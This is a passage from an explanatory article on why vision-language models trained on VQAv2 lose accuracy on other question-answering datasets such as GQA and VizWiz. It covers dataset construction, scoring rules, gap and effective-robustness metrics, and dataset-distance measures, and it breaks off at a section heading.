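# Why vision-language models lose accuracy on test sets close to their training data

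## Visual question answering, its datasets and its scoring

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering ordinary-language questions about an image. Given a photograph of a street, a VQA model might have to name the color of a fire hydrant or count the people at a crossing. Researchers train these models on large sets of images, questions and answers, and normally test them on held-out examples from the same set. Models that do well on those examples often do much worse on another VQA dataset, even one that would look similar to a person.

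Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022), in *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, trained ALBEF, a vision-language model from 2021, on VQAv2, the most commonly used VQA dataset. The model scored 72.1% on VQAv2 questions held out from training, 50.1% on GQA, another set of questions about everyday photographs, and 19.8% on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. GQA and VizWiz are harder for ALBEF even when it is trained on them, but this explains only part of the drop. A copy trained on GQA scored 64.2% on GQA, and a copy trained on VizWiz scored 47.1% on VizWiz. Each of these scores is a target-trained reference, which is the score of the same kind of model trained on the test set's own training data. The VQAv2-trained model scored 14 points below this reference on GQA and 27 points below it on VizWiz.

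### How the models learn and how they answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text as input. Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model is trained on millions of images with captions. ALBEF's developers trained it to fill in words hidden from the captions, to predict whether a caption belonged to an image, and to give matching images and captions similar internal representations. The version of ALBEF in the example above was pretrained on about 14 million images. ViLBERT, an earlier model that Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues also tested, was pretrained on about 3 million.

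The next stage is fine-tuning, in which the model trains further on the images, questions and answers of one dataset. In these experiments, it makes twenty passes through the data. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer questions, but also exposes it to all the dataset's other regularities, such as the usual wording of questions about furniture, or the number that is usually right when a question begins "How many".

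The fine-tuned model can produce its answer in two ways. A classifier model picks from a fixed list, normally the most frequent answers in its fine-tuning data. For VQAv2, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues used a list of 3,129 answers, which covers 98% of the questions. Answers in Visual Genome are more varied, and a list of 3,449 covers only 77% of its questions, so even a classifier that always chose correctly when the answer was on its list would miss nearly a quarter of them. A generative model writes its answer piece by piece, each piece depending on the image, the question and what it has written so far. It can give an answer that never occurred in fine-tuning, though it is still less likely to produce a phrase that was rare there. The ALBEF scores above come from the generative version, so answers missing from a list cannot explain them.

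Neither model is recent. In the slides for the same paper, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2023) list the best VQAv2 score as of March 2023 as 84.3%, by a model called PaLI. The two older models are still useful here because their training data is public. According to *OODBench* (2026), the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar examples becomes ill-defined when a model's developers do not disclose its training data.

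### The four main datasets

Most of the evidence on VQA comes from four datasets. In the table below, the frequent answers for VQAv2, GQA and Visual Genome come from *Domain-robust VQA with diverse datasets and methods but no target labels* (Zhang, Maidment and colleagues, 2021). The shares of one-word answers come from Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues.

| Dataset | Image source | Who or what wrote the questions | Answers per question | Typical answers | Size |
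|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | COCO photographs | Crowd workers, typing | 10 | "yes", "no", "2", "white"; 89% are one word | About 200,000 images, 1.1 million questions |
| GQA | Visual Genome photographs, plus about 5,000 others for testing | A program | 1 | "yes", "no", "left", "right"; 81% are one word | 113,018 images, 22.7 million questions (1.7 million in the balanced version) |
| Visual Genome | Flickr photographs, many of them also in COCO | Crowd workers, typing | 1 | "1", "white", "daytime"; 57% are one word | 108,249 images, 1.7 million questions |
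| VizWiz | Blind people's phones | The same blind people, speaking | 10 | "unanswerable", "10 euros", "green"; 67% are one word | 31,173 images, each with one question |

VQAv2 was made to fix a weakness in an earlier dataset. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, took photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each, and asked crowd workers for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but not a person. Ten other workers then answered each question. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". A model could score well by relying on these answer priors (how often each answer occurs for a given type of question, whatever the image shows) and hardly use the image.

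Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the priors by showing workers a question, its image and 24 similar images, and asking them to pick a similar image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. VQAv2 combines the old and new images. This only partly weakened the priors, because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. For example, few photographs in COCO show a banana that is not yellow.

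Visual Genome began as an attempt to describe photographs exhaustively, object by object. In *Visual Genome*, Krishna, Zhu and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write about 17 questions and answers per image, some on the whole image and others on a marked region. Every question had to start with a word such as "who", "what" or "why", so the dataset has no yes/no questions. In VQAv2, by contrast, "yes" and "no" are the two most common answers.

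*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) used a program to turn Visual Genome's descriptions into questions. The program takes a graph of the objects in an image, their attributes and their relations, and uses it to fill in one of 524 sentence patterns. It can nest one description inside another, as in "Is there any milk in the bowl to the left of the apple?" Hudson and Manning then selectively discarded questions until the answers within each group were more evenly spread. GQA has 1,878 possible answers and, unlike VQAv2, no counting questions.

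The images and questions in VizWiz come from a phone application that let blind people photograph something, speak a question and get an answer from a stranger. For *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) removed images that might identify someone and collected ten new answers per question from crowd workers. Many photographs are blurred, dark or badly framed because the photographer could not check them. Some recordings start late and cut off the beginning of the question, as in "oven set to thanks?" For 28.6% of the questions, at least half of the ten answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image".

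The share of unanswerable questions in VizWiz matters a great deal for interpreting its scores. Gurari and colleagues tested three VQAv2-trained classifiers on VizWiz and got accuracies of about 14%; fine-tuning on VizWiz raised them to about 47%. In their breakdown by answer type, 34.6% of the questions have the answer "unanswerable". One classifier improved from 7% to 78% on those, but only from 14% to 28% on the large group of answerable questions that are neither yes/no nor counting questions. Weighted by how common each type is, about three quarters of that classifier's improvement came from the unanswerable questions. Recognizing that a photograph is unusable is a real skill, but a narrower one than the headline scores suggest. The instructions to the original VQA annotators had no special reply for such cases.

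The datasets share many images, but published counts of the overlap differ. Krishna and colleagues describe all 108,249 Visual Genome images as belonging to COCO. Anderson and colleagues, in *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017), found only about 51,000 of them in the COCO captions dataset. Both counts can be right if the larger one refers to the full COCO collection of 328,000 images, since VQAv2 and the captions dataset use a smaller release. Either way, a large part of Visual Genome comes from the same COCO release as the VQAv2 images, and the rest are similar Flickr photographs. GQA takes nearly all its images from Visual Genome. VizWiz uses none of these sources.

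Stanford warns on its GQA evaluation page that image features trained on all of Visual Genome may give "false" scores on GQA's validation set, because the same images occur in both. ALBEF's pretraining data included COCO and Visual Genome, so it probably already contained most of GQA's photographs, with captions. Unfamiliar images are therefore a poor explanation for the 14 points that the VQAv2-trained model lost on GQA, and the questions and answers are a more likely cause. On VizWiz, unfamiliar images may well have contributed to the loss.

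### In-distribution, near and far

An in-distribution test uses unseen examples collected the same way as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from another distribution, here usually a different dataset for the same task. The gap is the accuracy lost between the first test and the second, and researchers calculate it in several ways.

Some studies also divide OOD tests into near and far. The terms come from OOD detection, the task of spotting inputs that do not belong to any category in a given dataset. According to the survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), far OOD samples are clearly distinct from the familiar data, while near OOD samples resemble it visually. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025), a benchmark of fine-tuned VQA models, applies the terms to question answering. It defines a near OOD dataset as one that is perceptually similar to the training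 data but differs in meaning, and a far OOD dataset as one that differs in both. The benchmark has six near datasets and three far ones relative to VQAv2. In the far datasets, both the images and the text come from other sources.

By that standard, GQA and Visual Genome are near VQAv2, and VizWiz is far from it. Other standards would give different results. *Inductive Visual Logic for Few-Shot Out-Of-Distribution Adaptation in VLMs* (2026) divides datasets mainly by the measured distance between their images and those of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. That distance doesn't depend on how questions are worded, so GQA's nested phrasing would not affect it.

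Classifying shifts by what has changed is more useful for finding causes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sets out the standard machine-learning names for the main cases. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, label shift is a change in how often each answer occurs, and concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

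VQA has two inputs, so covariate shift splits in two. If *v* is the image, *q* the question and *a* the answer, the following can change separately:

- **The images, *P(v)*.** VizWiz photographs are blurred and badly framed; COCO photographs mostly are not.
- **The questions, *P(q)*.** A GQA question may locate an object by way of two others. A VizWiz question is often just "What is this?"
- **The answer frequencies, *P(a)*, or *P(a|q)* for a given type of question.** "Tennis" is a good guess about sport in the original VQA dataset and a worse one in VQAv2.
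- **The labelling rule, *P(a|v,q)*.** The same image and question can have different right answers in two datasets. Annotators with instructions to write "unsuitable image" will use it for a blurred soup can, where others might guess at the soup.

Zhang and colleagues list these distributions, among others, as ways in which VQA datasets can differ. They measured only the shifts in images and questions. Their results agree with the account of the sources above, with the images in GQA and Visual Genome close to those in VQAv2 and the images in VizWiz much further away.

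Moving from VQAv2 to VizWiz changes all four at once, so a low score on VizWiz alone doesn't show which change caused it. The move from the original VQA dataset to VQAv2 is much easier to interpret, because the image source and the questions stay the same and mainly the answer frequencies differ. Goyal and colleagues trained the model that had won the 2016 VQA Challenge on the original dataset and tested it on both. It scored 60.4% on the original and 54.2% on VQAv2. When they retrained it on a portion of VQAv2 about as large as the original training set, its VQAv2 score rose only to 56.1%. Less than a third of the six-point drop came from learning the wrong frequencies. The rest remained after retraining, as one would expect if guessing is right less often on VQAv2.

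### How VQA accuracy works

GQA and Visual Genome have one reference answer per question. A model gets one point for matching it exactly and none otherwise. VQAv2 and VizWiz have ten reference answers per question, and their scoring gives partial credit because people disagree on the answers.

Papers state the scoring rule in two forms that do not look equivalent. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues defined the score of an answer that *k* of the ten annotators gave as min(*k*/3, 1), so three matches earn 1. Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues write it as min(1, 0.3 × *k*), so three matches earn 0.9. The difference comes from an averaging step. A human annotator's answer is scored against the other nine. VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains that, for consistency with those human scores, the official program also compares a model's answer with nine annotators at a time, then averages the scores over all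 ten possible sets of nine.

Suppose *k* annotators gave the model's answer. Leaving out one annotator removes a match in *k* of the ten sets, which then contain *k* − 1 matches. The other 10 − *k* sets keep all *k*. The score is therefore

[*k* × min((*k* − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − *k*) × min(*k*/3, 1)] / 10.

| Annotators who gave the answer | Average over the ten sets of nine | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1 × 0 + 9 × 1/3) / 10 | 0.3 |
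| 2 | (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 | 0.6 |
| 3 | (3 × 2/3 + 7 × 1) / 10 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | every set has at least three matches | 1 |

The expression simplifies to 0.3 × *k* for up to three matches and to 1 for four or more. The second formula is the first one after averaging. A paper that applies min(*k*/3, 1) directly to all ten answers will report slightly higher scores, by at most 0.1 on any question.

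In an example from *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018), annotators were asked how some vegetables had been cut. Four wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". A model scores 1 for "diced", 0.6 for "cubed" or "squares", and 0.3 for "with knife". Before comparing answers, the official program converts everything to lower case, turns number words into digits, and strips articles and most punctuation. It does not match synonyms, so a correct answer in words that no annotator used scores 0.

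The highest achievable score also differs between datasets. Jolly and colleagues found that all ten annotators agreed on 33% of VQAv2 validation questions but on only 3% of those in VizWiz. The agreement levels that Gurari and colleagues report imply that a model that always gave the most popular answer would score about 93% on VizWiz. Their human annotators, scored against one another, reached 75%. On GQA, where Hudson and Manning took the majority of five people's answers, humans reached 89.3%. ALBEF's 72.1% on VQAv2 and 50.1% on GQA are therefore not quite comparable, since VQAv2 allows partial credit and GQA does not. Its 50.1% can be compared with the GQA-trained copy's 64.2%, because both scores come from the same questions and the same scoring rule.

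## How the size of a gap and the distance between datasets are calculated

Two papers can report very different gaps from the same test result, because they compare it with different scores. Let *s*(A→B) be the accuracy on dataset B of a model trained on dataset A. Three calculations are common:

- The drop from the source score, *s*(A→A) − *s*(A→B), is the accuracy a model loses when it leaves its training dataset.
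- The drop from the target-trained reference, *s*(B→B) − *s*(A→B), is how far it falls short of the same kind of model trained on B.
- The ratio to that reference, *s*(A→B) / *s*(B→B), expresses the same comparison as a percentage.

The cross-dataset scores of Zhang and colleagues show how much the choice matters. They worked with LXMERT, a transformer model pretrained on large amounts of images and text, and MAC, which answers through a chain of small reasoning steps. They trained each model on VQAv2 and tested it on four other datasets, then did the reverse. The four were GQA, Visual Genome, VQA Abstract, whose questions are about clip-art scenes, and CLEVR, whose questions are about computer-rendered blocks, balls and cylinders. LXMERT scored 67.6% on VQAv2. Its scores on the other datasets were as follows.

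| Test dataset | Trained on VQAv2 | Trained on the test dataset | Drop from 67.6 | Drop from target-trained reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 36.7 | 41.0 | 30.9 | 4.3 | 90% |
| GQA | 50.5 | 58.2 | 17.1 | 7.7 | 87% |
| VQA Abstract | 34.3 | 56.3 | 33.3 | 22.0 | 61% |
| CLEVR | 31.6 | 84.9 | 36.0 | 53.3 | 37% |

Visual Genome looks like a disaster by one measure and almost a success by the other. The drop from the source score has two parts:

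*s*(A→A) − *s*(A→B) = [*s*(A→A) − *s*(B→B)] + [*s*(B→B) − *s*(A→B)].

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the datasets when the model trains on each one's own data. The second is how far the model's accuracy on the target dataset falls below that of a model trained on the target. For Visual Genome, the two terms are 26.6 and 4.3 points, so most of the 30.9-point drop would remain even if the model were trained on Visual Genome. For CLEVR, they are −17.3 and 53.3 points. CLEVR is easy for a model trained on it, which offsets about a third of the 53.3-point loss and leaves a total drop of 36.0 points.

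The drop from the source score is still the right figure for judging how far a published VQAv2 score overstates performance elsewhere. The target-trained reference is better for finding causes, but it also has weaknesses. In these experiments, both models chose from the 1,000 most common answers across the five datasets. Visual Genome's answers are unusually varied, so the short list probably lowered both scores on that dataset. LXMERT's pretraining also included other data from GQA and VQAv2, so the VQAv2-trained copy had already been exposed to GQA's style of question, and its 87% may be inflated.

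The ratio also does not account for guessing. The two most frequent answers in CLEVR are "no" and "yes", so a model that only recognized yes/no questions would get some of them right by guessing. It is hard to say how much of the 31.6% reflects any understanding of the images.

The gap also depends on which dataset is used for training. LXMERT trained on Visual Genome scored 31.4% on VQAv2, 36.2 points below the model trained on VQAv2. When the VQAv2-trained model was tested on Visual Genome, the loss was 4.3 points. The first loss is larger probably because Visual Genome lacks yes/no questions. Any study that reports a single number for the gap between two datasets should specify which one was used for training.

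### Effective robustness

A model can have a smaller gap than another simply because its accuracy was lower to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores higher on both tests but drops nearly three times as much. A fair comparison requires knowing how large a drop is normal at each level of accuracy.

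Their answer is effective robustness. They collect many ordinary models, test each on both datasets and fit a line that predicts OOD accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. If β is the prediction from that line, the effective robustness of a model *f* is

ρ(*f*) = acc_OOD(*f*) − β(acc_ID(*f*)).

A positive value means that the model does better on the OOD test than is typical for a model with its ordinary accuracy. Zero means that its OOD accuracy is typical for such a model, even if the drop is large.

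Researchers fit the line on a stretched scale because a gain from 95% to 96% is usually harder to achieve than one from 50% to 51%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) uses the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Suppose the fitted line on this scale passes through zero with a slope of 0.7. A model with 80% in-distribution accuracy has a probit of 0.84. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.59, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 72.2%. For a model at 90%, the prediction is 81.5%. The model that fell from 80% to 75% therefore has an effective robustness of +2.8 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has −5.5 points.

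In image classification, such lines can fit very closely. Taori and colleagues fitted one to 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, and it explained almost all the variation in accuracy on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. Miller and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models across several tasks. On two re-collected versions of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled pictures, the fit had an *R*² above 0.99, and changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data moved models along the same line. Much of what looks like improved robustness is therefore just improved accuracy. The clearest exceptions in Taori and colleagues' study had trained on far more data, but they were only one or two percentage points above the line on the re-collected test set.

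A model can also have higher effective robustness but lower OOD accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy from a modification to a model. In a test on neighboring video frames, models made to resist deliberate tampering with their images were on average 6.7 points above the line. Yet the resistant versions of ResNet-50, a common network, scored on average 8.5 points lower on that test than the ordinary version.

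*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies the method to questions about written text, with fully fine-tuned models as the baseline. Two models are too few to fit a baseline for VQA, but judging by Zhang and colleagues' scores, different test sets may need different lines. When both models train on VQAv2, LXMERT scores 14.3 points higher than MAC on VQAv2 itself. Its lead is 18.5 points on GQA and 10.5 on Visual Genome, which also use photographs, but only 0.7 on VQA Abstract, which uses drawn scenes, and 1.8 on CLEVR, which uses rendered ones.

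### Where the line fails

For some shifts, a line fits the relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy poorly. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumors in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new images. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also gave a poor fit (*R*² = 0.44), although noise with the same statistical structure as the images gave a good one (0.93). Effective robustness means little when the fit is poor, because there is no "normal" drop to subtract.

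Pretraining is a more serious complication for vision-language models. In Miller and colleagues' test on wildlife photographs from unfamiliar cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. On satellite images and re-collected CIFAR-10 test sets, both kinds followed the same line. A VQA model could therefore be above a line because its pretraining data resembled the OOD test, rather than because of its design or fine-tuning. A fair baseline would need models with comparable pretraining.

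The relation can even reverse, with more accurate models doing worse out of distribution. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports such cases in the same tumor data and in four of five other datasets. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this reversal.

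In-distribution and OOD accuracy can also be positively correlated over a whole OOD test set but negatively correlated over much of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, wrote a program that searches an OOD test set for examples on which better in-distribution models do worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole OOD set and −0.60 over a selected 77% of it. A search for such examples will tend to find some, but they checked the selected examples on models not used in the search, and random selections of the same size kept the positive correlation. VQA scores average over yes/no, counting and open questions, so they could easily hide a similar pattern.

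*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the line itself to test sets on which harmful shortcuts still work. In VQA, for example, if "2" is the usual answer to "How many" questions in both datasets, a model that guesses "2" will score higher on both. A close fit to the line is therefore no evidence that the model has avoided the shortcut.

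### Sampling error

An accuracy *p* on *n* independent questions has a standard error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The standard fine-tuned model in *FRAMES-VQA* scores 23% on 3,173 VizWiz questions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±1.5 points. On the 214,354 validation questions of VQAv2, the interval is about ±0.15 points, or somewhat wider in practice because many questions share an image.

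Miller and colleagues show a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for each accuracy. This interval assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, which suits GQA and Visual Genome. VQAv2 and VizWiz give partial credit, so their intervals should come from a bootstrap, which draws images at random with replacement, recalculates the score and repeats this about a thousand times. To measure a model's drop from the target-trained reference, each draw should score both models and record the difference, because both answer the same questions. This usually gives a tighter interval than one calculated from separate errors for the two models.

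The fitted line also has some error. Taori and colleagues refitted theirs to 1,000 bootstrap samples and drew a 95% band around it. An effective robustness value smaller than the width of that band is not worth interpreting.

None of this accounts for variation between training runs, which can be larger. Zhang and colleagues report MAC's accuracy on VQAv2 as 53.3% in one experiment and 54.0% in another. Chance may not explain all of that 0.7-point difference, since the experiments may have been set up differently, but LXMERT's lead on VQA Abstract is also only 0.7 points.

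### Telling datasets apart with a classifier

A distance between datasets describes how much the data differ, without reference to any VQA model's accuracy. Theory offers a link between the two. In the form that Miller and colleagues give,

|acc_D(*f*) − acc_D′(*f*)| ≤ *d*(D, D′),

where D and D′ are the two distributions and *d* is a measure such as total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that D and D′ assign to any one event. If the datasets are close, the drop from the source score has to be small.

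Chao, Hu and Sha (2018), in *Cross-Dataset Adaptation for Visual Question Answering*, measured how close two VQA datasets were with a game called "Name That Dataset!". They trained a small neural network to tell whether an example came from the original VQA dataset or from Visual7W, a multiple-choice dataset whose questions mostly begin with "what", "where", "how", "when", "why" or "who". They used 40,000 examples from each dataset for training and 20,000 more from each for testing. The network received only part of each example at a time.

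| What the classifier saw | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Image | 52.3% |
| Question | 76.3% |
| Correct answer | 74.7% |
| Question and correct answer | 79.8% |
| Wrong answer options | 95.8% |
| Question and all answer options | 97.5% |

VQA and Visual7W both use COCO photographs, and their images were almost impossible to tell apart. The wrong options revealed which dataset they came from because the people who collected them could choose nearly any words, and the two teams used different methods. Wrong options matter only for multiple-choice tests, so for open questions the relevant figures are those for the questions and correct answers. Yes/no questions, which Visual7W largely lacks, account for only part of the difference between the two sets of questions. When Chao and colleagues removed them from VQA, the classifier still identified the source of 69.7% of the questions.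 It used an average of word vectors, which ignores word order, so a stronger classifier might well have done better.

These percentages give lower bounds on the distance in the inequality. With equal numbers from each dataset, a classifier with accuracy *p* implies a total variation distance of at least 2*p* − 1, which is 0.05 for the images, 0.53 for the questions and 0.95 for the questions with all their options. The last bound means the inequality allows a drop of 95 points or more, so it doesn't help predict the drop.

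The observed drops were smaller and very unequal. With yes/no questions removed, a model trained on VQA scored 55.6% on VQA and 53.4% on Visual7W, a drop of 2.2 points. A model trained on Visual7W fell from 65.7% on Visual7W to 28.1% on VQA, a drop of 37.6 points. Guessing explains some of the difference, since Visual7W offers four options per question and VQA offers eighteen. On Visual7W, the VQA-trained model reached 81% of the score of the model trained on Visual7W. On VQA, the Visual7W-trained model reached 51% of the score of the model trained on VQA. After subtracting the score from random guessing (25% on Visual7W and about 6% on VQA), these ratios become 70% and 45%. The loss is still greater for the model trained on Visual7W, and a single classifier accuracy cannot reflect that difference.

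A classifier of this kind also uses every difference it can detect, relevant or not. If one dataset ended all its questions with two question marks, the classifier would reach 100% accuracy, even though the extra question mark might not lower a VQA model's accuracy.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and Mahalanobis distance

Other measures work on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a neural network represents an image or a sentence. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within each dataset with the average similarity across the two. For embeddings *x*₁ … *x*ₙ from one dataset and *y*₁ … *y*ₘ from the other,

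MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

The function *k* measures the similarity between two embeddings *x* and *y*. It is usually *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−γ‖*x* − *y*‖²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The result is close to zero if the datasets have the same distribution.

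Zhang and colleagues, who write the same expression without the square, calculated it from 10,000 images and 10,000 questions per dataset. For the content of images they used the last layer of ResNet-101, an image classifier, and for their visual texture an earlier layer. For the meaning of questions they used BERT, a language model, and for syntax 20 simple counts such as question length and number of prepositions. These are the distances from VQAv2:

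| Dataset | Image content | Image texture | Question meaning | Question syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| GQA | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| VizWiz | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| VQA Abstract | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| CLEVR | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

VizWiz's images are about ten times as far from VQAv2's as Visual Genome's are in content, and three times as far in texture. Distances in different columns are not comparable because each depends on the scale of its own embedding, so a syntax distance of 0.28 and an image distance of 0.21 does not mean that the syntax has shifted more.

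Mahalanobis distance applies to one example at a time. If μ is the average embedding of the training data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction, an example with embedding *z* has the score

*S*(*z*) = √((*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)).

If each embedding were a single number, this score would be its distance from the mean in standard deviations. If training questions averaged six words with a standard deviation of two, a twelve-word question would score 3. With many dimensions, the formula also accounts for features that vary together. *FRAMES-VQA* measures a test set's distance from VQAv2 by averaging the scores of its examples. It uses embeddings of the image alone, the question alone and the two together, mainly from PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model.

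Visual Genome is not among the *FRAMES-VQA* datasets, so it has no Mahalanobis score to compare with its MMD. Under standard fine-tuning, only VizWiz has images clearly shifted from the VQAv2 training images, while all three far datasets, including VizWiz, have shifted questions. A separate MMD calculation on 1,000 examples per dataset gives VizWiz values of 23.07 for images and 23.18 for questions, compared with 20.17 and 20.02 for VQAv2's own test data, all in units of 0.0001.

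The VQAv2 values are about 20, although a dataset compared with itself should score near zero. This is probably because the formula includes each embedding's similarity to itself, which is always 1. With 1,000 examples on each side, those terms alone add 2/1,000, or 20 units. The values suggest that γ was so large that hardly any two different examples counted as similar. Only the excess over 20 reflects differences between datasets, and by that measure VizWiz is far from VQAv2, while the rephrased or edited versions of VQAv2 are barely distinguishable from it.

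### Whether distance predicts loss

*FRAMES-VQA* reports that accuracy falls as Mahalanobis distance rises. For PaliGemma after standard fine-tuning on VQAv2, the correlations are −0.63 for question distance, −0.74 for image distance and −0.78 for the joint distance. These correlations are based on at most ten datasets. With ten, the 95% confidence intervals from Fisher's *z* transformation are −0.90 to approximately zero for questions, −0.93 to −0.21 for images and −0.95 to −0.30 for the joint distance. These intervals are too wide to show that image distance predicts accuracy better than question distance. The actual uncertainty is even greater, because the intervals assume that the datasets are independent, and several are edited or regrouped versions of VQAv2.

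The correlations also use accuracy itself rather than the drop relative to a model trained on the target dataset. Two of the three far datasets are TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image, and OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. Both might be hard even for a model trained on them. Distance could predict low accuracy here partly because the people who collected unusual datasets also set out to make them difficult.

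The choice of embedding also matters. *FRAMES-VQA* repeats the calculation for the pretrained model and for five ways of fine-tuning it, each with its own embeddings and accuracies. The correlation ranges from −0.52 to −0.86 for image distance, from −0.55 to −0.66 for question distance, and from −0.75 to −0.81 for joint distance. Image distance is therefore the best of the three predictors under one method and the worst under another. Embeddings from BERT and from ViT, an image-only network, change less between near and far datasets than PaliGemma's do. A claim that one dataset is "far" from another is therefore incomplete without the name of the network that produced the embeddings.

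Of the ten datasets, CV-VQA has the lowest distance scores, yet the fine-tuned model scores 17 points lower on it than on VQAv2. Its photographs have been edited to remove an object that matters to the question, which changes the right answer. *FRAMES-VQA* suggests the drop may be because the dataset is small or flawed. Another possibility is that the distances miss the edits, because erasing one of three dogs barely moves the embedding of the whole picture but changes the correct count from 3 to 2.

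Zhang and colleagues' scores allow a check against the target-trained reference, though on only four datasets. For both LXMERT and MAC, the ratios put the datasets in the same order as distance in image content does (Visual Genome, GQA, VQA Abstract, CLEVR). Distance in question meaning matches the ratios much less well, since VQA Abstract has the closest questions but the second-largest loss. The match with image content is not much evidence, because four datasets fall into a given order by chance one time in 24 and there were several distances to choose from.

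The pattern does not hold in the opposite direction. Of the four LXMERT models trained on other datasets and tested on VQAv2, the one trained on Visual Genome was the least accurate, at 31.4%, although Visual Genome's images are the closest to VQAv2's. The model trained on CLEVR reached 34.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GQA and Visual Genome are more useful sources for VQAv2 than CLEVR is, but for Visual Genome this holds only for the MAC model. MMD is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted the difference. The image and question distances also leave out the answers, so they would not reflect the problem a model has when it was never trained on "yes" and "no" answers.

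Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, ran a broader test, with 61 shifts and four versions of LLaVA, a model that holds conversations about images. They blurred or frosted the images, added typing errors or replaced words, brought in new photographs and translated the questions into six languages. In place of accuracy, they estimated how much information a model's response carries about the query, minus the amount in a reference answer. Their theory puts an upper limit on how far this quantity can fall. In the simplest case, where only the mix of inputs changes, the limit is

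*H* × (√JS(images) + √JS(text)) + 8Δ^(1/4).

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and is zero when the two are identical. *H* reflects how varied the answers are, and Δ reflects how much the model's responses differ from the reference answers on the two datasets.

The estimated limit had a correlation of 0.746 with the actual fall for artificial shifts and 0.565 for natural ones, where it explained about a third of the variation. Even that overstates how much distance explains, because Δ already contains information about the model's errors. Oh and colleagues found a weaker correlation when they removed Δ and used only the image and text divergences. The 27 natural shifts also overlap heavily, because they combine four sets of images with seven languages. The results support the general claim that larger shifts cause larger falls, but they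 are not enough to forecast the fall for a particular dataset.

Comparing models with each other may work better than comparing datasets. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the rate at which two models give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. When in-distribution and OOD accuracy are linearly related across models, in-distribution and OOD agreement are too, and the agreement line can be used to estimate OOD accuracy. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), predictions from agreement had rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 with performance on two shifted image sets. Both results are for image classification. VQA models trained on the same dataset share its answer priors, so two of them may both answer "2" to a counting question without counting anything.

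## Training on one dataset and testing on another

The most direct way to measure the gap is to train a copy of one model on each of several datasets and test every copy on all of them. Each copy trains only on its own dataset and is not adapted to the others. The scores form a square table called a transfer matrix, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test. The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores. Any other score can be compared with the diagonal score in its column to find the drop from the target-trained reference, or with the one in its row to find the drop from the source score.

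### ViLBERT and ALBEF on four datasets

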